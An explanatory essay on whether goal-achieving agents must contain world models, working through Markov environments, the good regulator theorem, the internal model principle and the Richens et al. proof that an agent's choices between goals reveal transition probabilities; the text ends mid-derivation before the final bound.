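# What an agent's success at reaching goals reveals about its internal model of the world

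## What does it mean for an agent to have a model of the world?

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, a *world model* is an agent's internal representation of its surroundings, which it could use to predict what an action would lead to before taking it. An agent is anything that observes and acts in pursuit of goals, such as an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Psychologists and engineers have disagreed for decades about whether a capable agent needs a world model. In the past few years, theorists have addressed part of this question mathematically. They have proved, under stated assumptions, that if an agent succeeds at enough different goals, an observer who sees only its choices can compute how the agent's environment works.

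*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot facing a faulty machine. The robot can succeed either by repairing the machine or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. To make the repair, it must carry out a fixed series of actions and get the right result from each. A delicate repair is likely to fail, and so is a search for an engineer when few are around. If the robot nearly always succeeds, what has an observer learned about it?

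We can conclude little about a robot's model of the world from its success at one goal. In a building full of engineers, a robot with one fixed rule, "always fetch the engineer", would do just as well, even though the rule contains nothing about how likely a repair is to work. We can reasonably suspect that the robot has some grasp of its surroundings only if it keeps choosing well when the goals vary, such as repairing a machine without engineers, repairing two machines, or completing a repair within two attempts. Making that suspicion precise takes a few definitions.

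### A world with three states

An *environment* is a set of states and a set of actions, with fixed chances of moving from one state to another and no built-in reward. It is technically called a controlled Markov process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The robot's environment has three states. In F, the machine is faulty and the robot is alone with it; in E, the machine is faulty and an engineer has arrived; and in R, the machine is running. The robot has two actions, *repair* and *fetch*. The numbers in this example are invented.

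| State | Action | Chance of F next | Chance of E next | Chance of R next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | repair | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| F | fetch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| E | repair | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| E | fetch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | repair | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| R | fetch | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Each entry is a *transition probability*, written p(s′ | s, a), which is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, p(R | F, repair) = 0.6. Repairing a machine that already runs breaks it one time in five. Richens and colleagues also assume that the environment is finite, that its probabilities do not change over time, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The table meets the last condition because a running machine sometimes breaks down, and the robot can reach E from F.

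A *goal*, written ψ, is a condition that should be met now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can combine in sequence (first this, then that) or as alternatives (this or that). A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in sequence. A repair that needs ten correct steps has depth ten, and alerting an engineer has depth one. The goal of doing either one has depth ten, the larger of the two.

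A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal ψ as an input, so the next action is a = π(h, ψ), where h is the history of states and actions so far. Because a policy specifies only inputs and outputs, two robots with completely different internal workings have the same policy if they would act alike in every situation.

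The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one:

P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest chance any policy has of achieving ψ)

The inequality must hold for every starting state and every goal up to the chosen depth. Suppose the robot is in F and the goal is "at the next step, the machine is running or an engineer is here". Fetching succeeds with chance 0.9 and repairing with chance 0.6. A robot that tries the repair gets two thirds of the best possible chance, so its failure rate is at least one third. The name "failure rate" is slightly misleading, because δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would reach some goal one time in a hundred, an agent that does equally well has a failure rate of zero on that goal.

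A robot with δ = 0 would fetch the engineer in this case, so an observer could infer that fetching is at least as likely to work as repairing, but not by how much, since any repair chance between 0 and 0.9 would justify the same choice. If the goal is instead "the machine is eventually running", the observer learns nothing from the robot's choice. A robot that keeps attempting repairs reaches this goal with probability one, because it can try again after every failure, and so does a robot that fetches the engineer first. What an observer can learn therefore depends on the goals as much as on the agent, and it takes a carefully designed series of such comparisons to estimate the actual probabilities.

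### One label, several things

The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among the things now called world models. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that the shared label conflates distinct commitments, and they separate representations, predictors and causal models. The distinction matters here because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

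A *state representation* is a set of internal variables that record how the world currently stands. Some research on game-playing networks uses "world model" in this sense, to mean an internal record of the board. In the robot's case, it would be a signal that reliably takes one value in F, another in E and a third in R. Such a signal shows which rows of the table apply, but not the numbers in them.

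Richens and colleagues define a *predictive world model* as an approximation p̂ of all the transition probabilities, with every entry within some error ε of the true one. In a Markov environment, these one-step predictions are enough to simulate everything, because one can chain them. Suppose the robot is given a new goal, to have the machine running exactly two steps from now. Fetching first and then repairing works with chance 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915. Repairing first, then leaving the machine alone if it runs and trying again if it does not, works with chance 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. Anyone with the table of transition probabilities can work this out without touching the machine. The predictions do have to be about the world, though. Zhu gives the degenerate case of a network that encodes every history as the same constant, which lets it predict its own next internal state perfectly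 but makes the prediction useless.

A *causal model* specifies mechanisms, meaning which parts of the world affect which others, so that one can work out the result of changing a part. Whether the table gives the effects of actions or only predictions depends on where its numbers came from. Suppose someone filled it in from the logs of human technicians, who attempted repairs only when the damage looked slight and never recorded how it looked. Repairs in the logs might succeed nine times in ten. That figure would be a good prediction of what happens when a technician tries a repair, but a bad guide for a robot that tries one on everything. According to Kori and Russo, a prediction conditioned on an action gives the effect of an intervention when the data come from randomised actions or, more broadly, when no unmeasured factor influences both action and outcome once the state is fixed. The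 data must also include each action in each relevant state.

Even a perfectly accurate transition table cannot answer some causal questions. Suppose the state includes the motor's temperature and its vibration. The table could give the correct probabilities for both after every action the robot can take, and still be equally consistent with heat causing the vibration and with vibration causing the heat. Richens and colleagues make this point in general terms, for any two variables that change together. Predicting what cooling the motor would do therefore requires more than the table. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, ranks questions of this sort on three levels. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) illustrates the levels by asking what a symptom reveals about a disease, whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache,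 and whether the aspirin someone took stopped their headache.

### Explicit and implicit models

Any of these models can be explicit or implicit, and most of the controversy is about the implicit ones. An *explicit* model is a component whose job is to predict. An engineer can give it a state and an action, then check its forecast against what happens. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, for example, learns a model of how positions develop and searches through the futures that the model generates. An *implicit* model is knowledge spread through a policy, without what Oh calls a "standalone dynamics function" that anyone could query. RT-2, a Google system for controlling robots, learned from demonstrations to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. If it has a model of how objects behave, that model isn't a separate component.

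In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, the terms "model-based" and "model-free" describe how engineers build and train an agent. They do not specify what the agent contains after training, and a model-free agent could still have a rather good implicit model of the world.

The word "implicit" can be used so loosely that it means nothing. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, defines implicit world modelling as learning to map sensory inputs directly to actions without constructing an explicit representation of the environment's states or dynamics. A robot that learned to fetch the engineer every time would meet that definition, and whether capable agents have world models is then no longer an interesting question. The theorems use a stricter standard, which is that the model must be *recoverable*: someone could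 compute p̂ from the agent's policy, given the stated assumptions, within a known error. The robot that always fetches the engineer fails that test, because its policy would be the same whether repairs worked nine times in ten or never.

### The dispute over whether agents need models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik made the classic case for internal models in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His standard example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations of different frequencies as tides do. Craik hypothesised that thinking has the same three stages as using such a machine. The thinker translates the situation into symbols, lets the symbols interact, and translates the result back into an expectation or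 an act. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head, pick the best, and react to dangers before they arrive.

Decades later, Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist at Princeton, independently developed a theory of mental models, which began as an account of how people understand what they hear and read and became a theory of reasoning. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, note that Craik had left reasoning to verbal rules, whereas in their theory people reason by building models of the possibilities and checking what holds in them. Some of their best evidence is that people make predictable mistakes. In one example, people are told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. They are then told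 that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most conclude that she is looking at the TV. This does not follow, because the part about Mark may be the true one, and Jane can kneel without looking at anything. The error makes sense if people picture each possibility as a scene and leave out what is false in it. This is decent evidence about how humans reason from sentences, but it bears much less on whether a robot needs a model to find its way to an engineer.

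Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took the opposite view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He argued that the world is its own best model, because an agent that can look again at any moment has no need to store a copy. His robots ran on layers of simple mechanisms, each triggered by its own cue. In such a robot, a looming object triggers a module that makes it stop short, overriding whatever else it is doing. Kirsh (1991), in a fairly sympathetic reply titled *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, writes that the robot behaves *as if* it were choosing between many goals, sometimes feeding and sometimes fleeing, although nothing in it predicts the effect of any action. Behaviour that looks goal-directed may therefore not be enough to infer that an agent has a model.

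Kirsh replied that this works only where the agent's immediate surroundings supply enough cues. A jigsaw puzzle meets this condition because the player can see whether a piece fits, and one good placement never spoils another, so there is no need to look ahead. Many other tasks do not meet it. Kirsh's examples include dealing with other agents, preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses, following advice, and making room in a refrigerator for a new pot. The maintenance robot's choice is also a harder case, since the robot cannot tell from the faulty machine whether an engineer is in the building.

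Kirsh's reply is incomplete as an argument for world models, though. He was arguing against the claim that behaviour needs no *concepts*, and he thought that plenty of concept-based thinking gets by without an articulated world model. He also wrote that where distant consequences matter, a creature must be able to remember, reason or ask for advice, unless it is "pre-tuned to the future". A trained policy is arguably pre-tuned in this way, because months of training have already fitted its reactions to consequences that it never computes when it acts. The question is then whether an agent could be pre-tuned for a great many different goals without its policy containing, in some form, the facts about the world that a model would contain.

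### Sufficient and necessary

Much of this dispute mixes up two claims. The first is that a model is *sufficient* for good behaviour, meaning that an agent which has one can act well. This is not really in doubt. As Zhu sets out, standard planning methods such as dynamic programming can compute the best policy from the transition probabilities and a stated objective. A laptop can do this for a small environment; the computation may be infeasible for a large one, but that is a separate problem. Craik also argued for sufficiency. He wrote that modelling is "one way that 'works'", and granted that a mind may not function only in this way. Every success of a system like MuZero is further evidence that a model is sufficient.

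A model is *necessary* if no agent could do as well without one. Examples of successful agents that use models can't establish this, because the claim covers every possible agent, including designs nobody has tried, and one counterexample refutes it. Brooks's robots are a reasonable counterexample to the broad claim that all competent behaviour needs a world model. So is the always-fetch robot, which does as well as possible at its one goal in the three-state world. To avoid such counterexamples, a necessity claim has to specify how many goals the agent must pursue, what kind of goals they are, and how well it must do at them.

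Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent keeps its failure rate below a bound across a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals, its policy determines an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned. They say it shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. Craik's model was a working mechanism that simulates events before they happen, and Brooks could accept the theorem while still denying that his robots contain any such mechanism.

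That leaves two sources of evidence, the agent's choices and its internals. An observer can give the agent goals, record what it does, and compute the transition probabilities that its choices imply. This requires no access to the internals, so it works even when a company keeps a network's weights private. With access, researchers can train small models called probes to read facts about the world from a network's activations, then alter those activations to see whether behaviour changes to match. Because a network's policy is a function of its activations, whatever an observer can recover from the choices must also be in the internals. But an agent might have learned its environment thoroughly and still plan badly. In that case, as Richens and colleagues concede, its choices can understate what it knows, and a probe may find more.

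## Did the good regulator theorem show that control requires a model?

The best-known attempt to prove that control requires a model is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. According to its abstract, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must model its environment.

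Researchers still cite the result in roughly those terms. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, take it to mean that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) collects further examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics, including a guide for new robotics students that cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. The proof does not support these claims, and it is short enough to go through in full.

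### What the proof establishes

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action (no longer the running machine of the earlier example), and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

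It is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Suppose a controller reads the weather and sets a building's heating and cooling. Half the days are cold, a quarter mild and a quarter hot. The entries below are the resulting indoor temperatures, which are again invented. The cooler switches off at 20 °C, so it does nothing on cold or mild days.

| Weather (S) | Heat | Idle | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
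| Cold | 20 °C | 12 °C | 12 °C |
| Mild | 26 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Hot | 32 °C | 26 °C | 20 °C |

Suppose a regulator heats on cold days, cools on hot days, and on mild days heats or idles with equal probability. The room is at 20 °C with probability 7/8 and at 26 °C with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of about 0.54 bits. Moving probability from the less common temperature to the more common one would lower the entropy. If the regulator always idles on mild days, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero.

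The same method works in general. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, shifting probability towards the outcome that is more likely overall makes the distribution of Z more uneven, which always lowers its entropy. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers it. So a regulator that produces two different outcomes in one state cannot be optimal. This result is Conant and Ashby's lemma, which makes up most of the proof.

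The remaining randomness doesn't affect the outcome. On mild days, idling and cooling both leave the room at 20 °C, so a regulator that tosses a coin between those actions is still optimal. Conant and Ashby call this randomness unnecessary complexity and remove it by picking one of the actions. The resulting regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so its action is a function of the state, R = h(S), and the function h is what they mean by a model.

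The title is false even by the paper's own definitions, because the regulator that tosses a coin to choose between idling and cooling is optimal but is not a model. Conant and Ashby concede this, but add that all such exceptions are unnecessarily complex. Thobani doubts that they all are, since a perfectly noiseless device may be harder to build than a slightly noisy one.

A bigger problem is that the theorem requires very little of a model. A regulator that heats on cold days and cools on all the others is optimal here, even though it acts the same on mild days as on hot ones. The proof also gives the regulator the state S as an input, so the regulator doesn't have to work out the state and could just be a three-line list of what to do on each kind of day.

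Now move the controller to a deep cellar, which stays at 14 °C in any weather unless someone heats or cools it.

| Weather (S) | Heat | Idle | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 18 °C | 14 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild | 19 °C | 14 °C | 11 °C |
| Hot | 20 °C | 14 °C | 12 °C |

Always idling gives an entropy of zero, and it is the only regulator that does so, because 14 °C is the only temperature that appears in every row. The theorem still holds, since a constant is a function of S. But the action carries no information about the weather, so unplugging the weather sensor would change nothing. Thobani's example is a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in, where a putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator and models nothing. The cellar is slightly worse for the theorem, because the constant action is the only optimal one there.

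A regulator can also keep entropy low without reaching its goal. If the goal is 20 °C, a heater that holds a room at 35 °C in all weather is, by this definition, as good a regulator as one that holds it at 20 °C. Conant and Ashby began with a more natural criterion, that the outcome must fall in a set of good outcomes, but switched to entropy, which also works when one can classify outcomes but not measure them. On Thobani's charitable reading, keeping an outcome inside a narrow target usually requires low entropy. That is reasonable, but it makes low entropy only one part of regulating well.

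Conant and Ashby seem to have known how much their result depended on their definitions. They considered a range of things that people call models, from a table-top Chartres cathedral to a subway map that preserves only the connections between stations, and remarked that one could apparently make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definitions. They thought they had found one case worth stating anyway. Their theorem is correct, but it is about random variables and shows that the best regulator never needs to randomise.

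### Remembering before the task is known

In 2021 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, published a repaired version of the theorem in which the model serves a purpose. The regulator no longer sees the state S directly. It receives an observation X, which may leave S uncertain, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Only the posterior distribution P(S | X), the probability of each state given the observation, matters for its decision. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision problem after both, so treating them differently would add complexity with no benefit. The simplest optimal regulator therefore acts *as if* it calculated the posterior and then discarded the observation.

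A later forum post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a similar result for entropy. The entropy case is harder because the best action after one observation can depend on what the regulator does after others. As the post explains, both versions constrain the regulator's policy but not its internal structure.

To draw conclusions about the regulator's internals, Wentworth adds a memory and a delay. The regulator observes X, stores a summary M, and loses access to X. It then learns Y, which determines the task, and must act using only M and Y.

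Suppose building-management software receives a weather forecast in the evening, stores a note, and learns the next morning which of two buildings it must look after. It can preheat the building or wait. If it waits and the day is cold, the pipes freeze, which costs 100. Preheating costs 40 in building A, so it is worth doing when the chance of cold is above 0.4. In building B it costs 60, so the threshold is 0.6.

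| Chance of cold, given the forecast | Best action in A | Best action in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.5 | Preheat | Wait |
| 0.8 | Preheat | Preheat |

If the software only managed building A, a note with two possible values would be enough, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.8 could share a value. Once it might have to manage building B, those forecasts need different values, because the best action in B is different for each and the software will no longer have the forecast when it chooses. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8 could still share a value. They would need different values only if there were a third building with a threshold between them.

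Wentworth's general argument runs the same way. He calls a set of tasks sufficiently rich if, for any two observations with different posteriors, there is at least one task on which the best actions differ. The regulator must then store different summaries for those observations, or it would act alike after both and do worse than it could after at least one. So M determines the posterior. If M also holds as little information as possible, observations with the same posterior get the same summary, since no task rewards keeping them apart. It follows that

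M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

and the summary is the posterior under another name.

This improves on the 1970 theorem because the regulator faces a variety of tasks. In the cellar, where the only task is to hold the temperature constant, the summary can be blank. But the conditions are strict. The regulator must be exactly optimal, and someone has to identify a part of it as the memory through which all the information passes. The requirement of minimal information is also important. Software that saved the forecast word for word would act just as well, but one could compute the posterior from its memory only in the sense that one could compute it from the forecast, so the memory would hardly count as a model.

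In the example, the summary records how likely tomorrow's weather is to be cold, so it is a probabilistic representation of the state. It would include transition probabilities only if we defined S to include them and the tasks depended on them.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, another forum post, objects that all this follows almost trivially from a standard idea in statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the smallest summary of some data that keeps everything relevant to a given question. An agent maximising one fixed utility needs to know only how much utility each option offers, so the post finds no conflict between regulator theorems and the success of model-free reinforcement learning. A reply, evidently by Wentworth, accepts this view of the original theorem and, at least to some extent, of his own version. The mathematics is indeed easy, but that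 doesn't settle the substantive question of whether real agents face tasks so varied that no smaller summary will do.

### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Control engineers have a different complaint. A commenter on the post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* pointed out that an ordinary thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature without modelling anything, and that the theorem does not apply to it because the set-up has no time in it and the regulator never observes the outcome Z. The author replied that the set-up is a toy model, of interest for the theory of agents rather than for building thermostats.

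The *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham developed for linear systems in the 1970s, does cover feedback over time. Informally, a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals that it must track or cancel. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives the integrator, a standard component of industrial controllers, as the familiar example. Suppose a room loses d degrees to the outside, the same amount at every step, and the controller adds uₜ degrees of heating. The remaining error is eₜ = d − uₜ. An integral controller changes its heating by a fraction k of the error:

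uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + k eₜ, and therefore eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) eₜ

With d = 10, k = 0.5 and no heating at the start, the error falls from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and on towards zero, while the heating rises through 5, 7.5 and 8.75 towards 10. The controller has no sensor for d, but its state ends up holding the value of d because it keeps adding up errors until none are left. Conant and Ashby had dismissed regulation by error as primitive, since a cow that relied on it would have to get cold before it started to warm itself. The integral controller has the same flaw in its early steps, but the error then vanishes.

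The adding-up is necessary because the error would return if the stored value leaked. Suppose uₜ₊₁ = a uₜ + k eₜ with a = 0.9. If the error were zero, the heating would fade by a tenth at each step, and the error would come back. The room settles at an error of (1 − a)d / (1 − a + k), which is about 1.7 degrees here. A controller of this form settles at zero error for every d only when a = 1. Once the error is gone, that controller follows the rule uₜ₊₁ = uₜ, the same rule as the disturbance, dₜ₊₁ = dₜ. This copied rule is the internal model. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, a controller would need a part that can oscillate at the same frequency by itself.

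The words "for every d" are essential, because a heater fixed at 10 degrees perfectly cancels a loss of 10 degrees without feedback or anything one would want to call a model. Wonham therefore makes two separate claims. The first is that a controller has an internal model if it works by error feedback and regulates perfectly. The second is that a controller must have both error feedback and an internal model if it keeps regulating perfectly when the system's parameters change, provided they can change in enough ways.

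Wonham's general version requires only states and rules for moving between them, not linear equations. It assumes that the outside world runs by itself, that the whole system eventually settles into a pattern that the outside world determines, and that regulation is then perfect. The result depends mainly on two other conditions. *Error feedback* means that, while regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. *Detectability* means that the full sequence of controller states is enough to identify the outside world's starting state.

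The forum exposition *The Internal Model Principle* then gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose two different states of the world occurred with the same controller state. Error feedback implies that the controller would go through the same sequence of states from then on in both cases, but detectability implies that the two sequences must differ. This is a contradiction, so each state of the world has its own controller state, and the controller's state changes in step with the world's.

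These assumptions are strong. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that noise breaks the error-feedback condition. A thermostat that has to hold a room within a degree of its target in gusty weather must keep reacting, so its state never evolves on its own. They also find it hard to motivate the assumption that, once the system has settled, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system.

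The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that the states match. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* gives the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. By this definition each clock models the other, although smashing one has no effect on the other. Thobani imagines a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and the rock stays there. Its location shows which kind of wave came first and its radiation shows how much time has passed, so its states, suitably grouped, match the waves indefinitely. The rock meets the criteria for an internal model although it controls nothing. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must yield predictions that an agent uses to guide its actions.

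This criticism applies less to the integral controller than to the rock, because the controller's stored value drives the heating. But the controller has very little information about its own effects. Suppose each unit of heating warms the room by b degrees rather than one. The error is then multiplied by 1 − bk at each step, and it still goes to zero for any b between 0 and 2/k. With k = 0.5, the same controller eventually removes the error whether a unit of heating adds half a degree or three degrees. An observer who knows only that the controller succeeds therefore cannot tell how much a unit of heating warms the room, which a table of transition probabilities would record.

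### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, avoid nearly all of these assumptions by defining a model differently. In their sense, a system has a model if an observer could consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. Their theorem applies to every regulator in a deterministic world where time moves in discrete steps, including regulators with poor sensors and organisms that regulate their own bodies.

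A simple thermostat shows how this works. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then reports "low" at 19 °C or below, "high" at 21 °C or above, and "medium" in between. A low reading switches the heater on, a high reading switches it off, and a medium reading leaves it as it is. If the heater is on at 19 °C, the temperature goes to 20, 21, 20 and back to 19, and this cycle repeats indefinitely.

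During this cycle, the heater is on only at 19 or 20 °C and off only at 20 or 21 °C. An observer can treat these sets as beliefs, so that a thermostat in its "on" state believes the room is at 19 or 20 °C. The beliefs also update consistently with the sensor's readings. One step of heating takes 19 or 20 °C to 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then reads "medium", the room must be at 20 °C, and the heater stays on, which fits the "on" belief. If it reads "high", the room must be at 21 °C, and the heater goes off, which fits the "off" belief.

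Virgo and colleagues count an agent as a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of pairs of agent and environment states, all of them good, that the combined system never leaves once inside. The belief attributed to each agent state is the set of environment states that appear with it in these pairs. Since the system never leaves the set of pairs, the environment's next state must be among the possibilities attached to the agent's next state. Consistent updating requires only this, provided that the imagined believer may forget details. The converse also holds, so an agent regulates successfully if and only if it can be interpreted in this way.

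Such generality means that practically everything has a model. A doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief is always that the world is in some situation where the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the doorstop's model trivial, in contrast to that of a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue. They suggest that the difference depends on how much the agent's state and its environment affect each other, but they don't yet have a way to measure this.

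The theorem has a more serious weakness for anyone who wants to learn about the world from the agent. To work out the thermostat's beliefs, the observer had to know already that heating adds a degree per step. The theorem takes the environment's rules as given and establishes that the regulator is compatible with them. An observer could put the same doorstop in a thousand buildings and interpret it as having a complete and accurate model of each one, but the observer would have supplied every model. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and whether such an interpretation implies anything about inner structure is a separate question. Unlike the model in Richens and colleagues' theorem, a model of this kind cannot be recovered from the agent's policy.

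## How can an agent's choices between goals reveal how its environment works?

The observer in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, originally titled *General agents need world models*) starts with much less information than the observer in Virgo and colleagues' work. It knows which states and actions exist but none of the transition probabilities, and it learns about them only by giving the agent a goal and seeing which action the agent takes first. If the agent is capable enough, the observer can recover all the transition probabilities from a suitable series of goals.

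The method is like offering a friend a series of bets on rain and using the point where the friend changes sides to estimate how likely they think rain is. The theorem also assumes that the agent bets well, so the point where it changes sides reflects the real probability and not just the agent's opinion.

### An either-or goal

Suppose the maintenance robot looks after an older machine. When the robot is alone with the faulty machine (state F), a repair attempt now succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, and otherwise the machine stays faulty. The rest of the table is unchanged. The observer wants to find this success probability, p = p(R | F, repair). To make the example easier to follow, the robot also has two new actions, lighting a green lamp and lighting a red lamp, neither of which changes the state.

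The observer picks a number of trials, here m = 10, and a threshold k, and sets the robot a diagnostic goal with two alternatives:

- light the green lamp now, and then succeed in at most k of the next ten repair attempts; or
- light the red lamp now, and then succeed in more than k of them.

Each repair the robot attempts in F is a trial, which succeeds if the machine is running at the next step. After each success, the machine has to break down again before the next trial. There is no deadline, so the robot can take as long as it likes over this.

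The robot can't undo its choice of lamp. If it lights the green lamp and then completes more than k repairs, it has failed. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls this a "one-shot binary commitment". The observer doesn't need to watch the ten trials, because the lamp already shows which outcome the robot is betting on.

In the formal definition of a goal, the lamp is one sub-goal and each trial adds two more. The agent must eventually attempt a repair in F, and then, at the next step, find the machine running (or not running). A goal with m trials therefore has depth n = 2m + 1, so ten trials give a depth of 21. "At most three successes" stands for a list of alternatives, one for each order of successes and failures that meets the condition. Of the 1,024 possible orders, 176 contain at most three successes, and the red option covers the other 848. In the proof, any two different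 actions can replace the lamps as signals, and one of them can be the action under test.

### Why nothing else in the environment matters

The choice of lamp is informative because the robot's best chance of success with either lamp depends only on p. Several of the theorem's assumptions guarantee this. In a finite environment where the robot can get from any state to any other, it always has a route back to F that might work. If it ends up off the route, it can try again from wherever it is, and with unlimited attempts it gets back to F with probability one. If a running machine never broke down, the robot could not make another attempt after its first success, and the argument would fail.

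The environment is also Markov and stationary (its probabilities never change), so each trial succeeds with the same chance p, whatever happened in the earlier ones, and the number of successes X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = r) = C(m, r) pʳ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ

Here C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose which r of the m trials succeed.

No policy can beat these odds. To prove this, Richens and colleagues imagine an extra action that carries the agent straight back to the state where the trials take place. Adding an action can never lower the best achievable chance of success. Even with it, the robot must still attempt ten repairs that each work with chance p, so its best chance is P(X ≤ k) with the green lamp and P(X > k) with the red one. Without the extra action, the robot has to find its own way back, but it always gets there eventually, so it can achieve the same chances.

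The other two assumptions are that the agent observes the state fully, so it knows when it is in F, and that its policy is deterministic, so the same goal in the same situation always leads to the same lamp. Later theorems relax both assumptions.

### Finding the switch

When k is small, "more than k" is the better bet, and when k is close to ten, "at most k" is. As the observer raises k from zero, a robot that bets well starts with the red lamp and ends with the green one. For p = 0.3 the odds are:

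| k | Chance of at most k (green) | Chance of more than k (red) | Perfect agent lights | Agent with δ = 0.5 may light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Red | Red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red | Either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green | Either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green | Green |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Green | Green |

A perfect agent first lights the green lamp at k = 3. This switch point, written k\*, is the median number of successes. The observer divides it by the number of trials and gets p̂ = k\*/m = 0.3.

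Getting the exact value is partly luck, because a perfect agent would switch at the same threshold for any p between about 0.26 and 0.355. But the median of a binomial distribution differs from its mean, mp, by at most one, so the estimate from a perfect agent is always within 1/m of the true value of p.

If the robot has a failure rate of δ = 0.5, it may light the wrong lamp as long as this leaves it with at least half of the best possible chance. At k = 2 the green lamp offers 0.38 against 0.62, which is more than half, so the robot may already switch to green there. At k = 3 the red lamp offers 0.35 against 0.65, just over half, so the robot may also stay with red until k = 4. At k = 1 and k = 4 the wrong lamp offers less than half of the best chance, so the robot must light the right one. The switch therefore falls at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

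An imperfect agent could even go back and forth, lighting green at 2, red at 3 and green again at 4. The proof still works, because it can use any red lamp followed by a green lamp at the next threshold, as long as both choices are within the failure rate. So instead of trying every threshold, the observer can start in the middle and repeatedly halve the range, which finds a switch among 1,000 trials with about ten goals.

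### From the switch to the bound

The rest of the derivation is short. Let x be the chance of success with the lamp that the agent lights, so that the other lamp offers 1 − x. The failure rate requires x ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − x), which rearranges to

x ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

This is 1/2 for a perfect agent and 1/3 when δ = 0.5. The agent lit green at k\*, so P(X ≤ k\*) is at least this large. It lit red at k\* − 1, betting on more than k\* − 1 successes, meaning at least k\*, so P(X ≥ k\*) is also at least this large. So k\* cannot lie far out in either tail of the distribution.

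A standard result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, limits how far. It states that any random quantity has a chance of at most 1/(1 + t²) of landing t or more standard deviations above its mean, and likewise below. If k\* lies t standard deviations from the mean, then

(1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ 1/(1 + t²), and therefore t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The number of successes has mean mp and standard deviation √(mp(1 − p)). So k\* differs from mp by at most √(mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)), and dividing by m gives the error in p̂:

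|p̂ − p| ≤ √(p(1 − p)/(m(1 − δ)))

Since m = (n − 1)/2, this is the theorem's bound in terms of goal depth:

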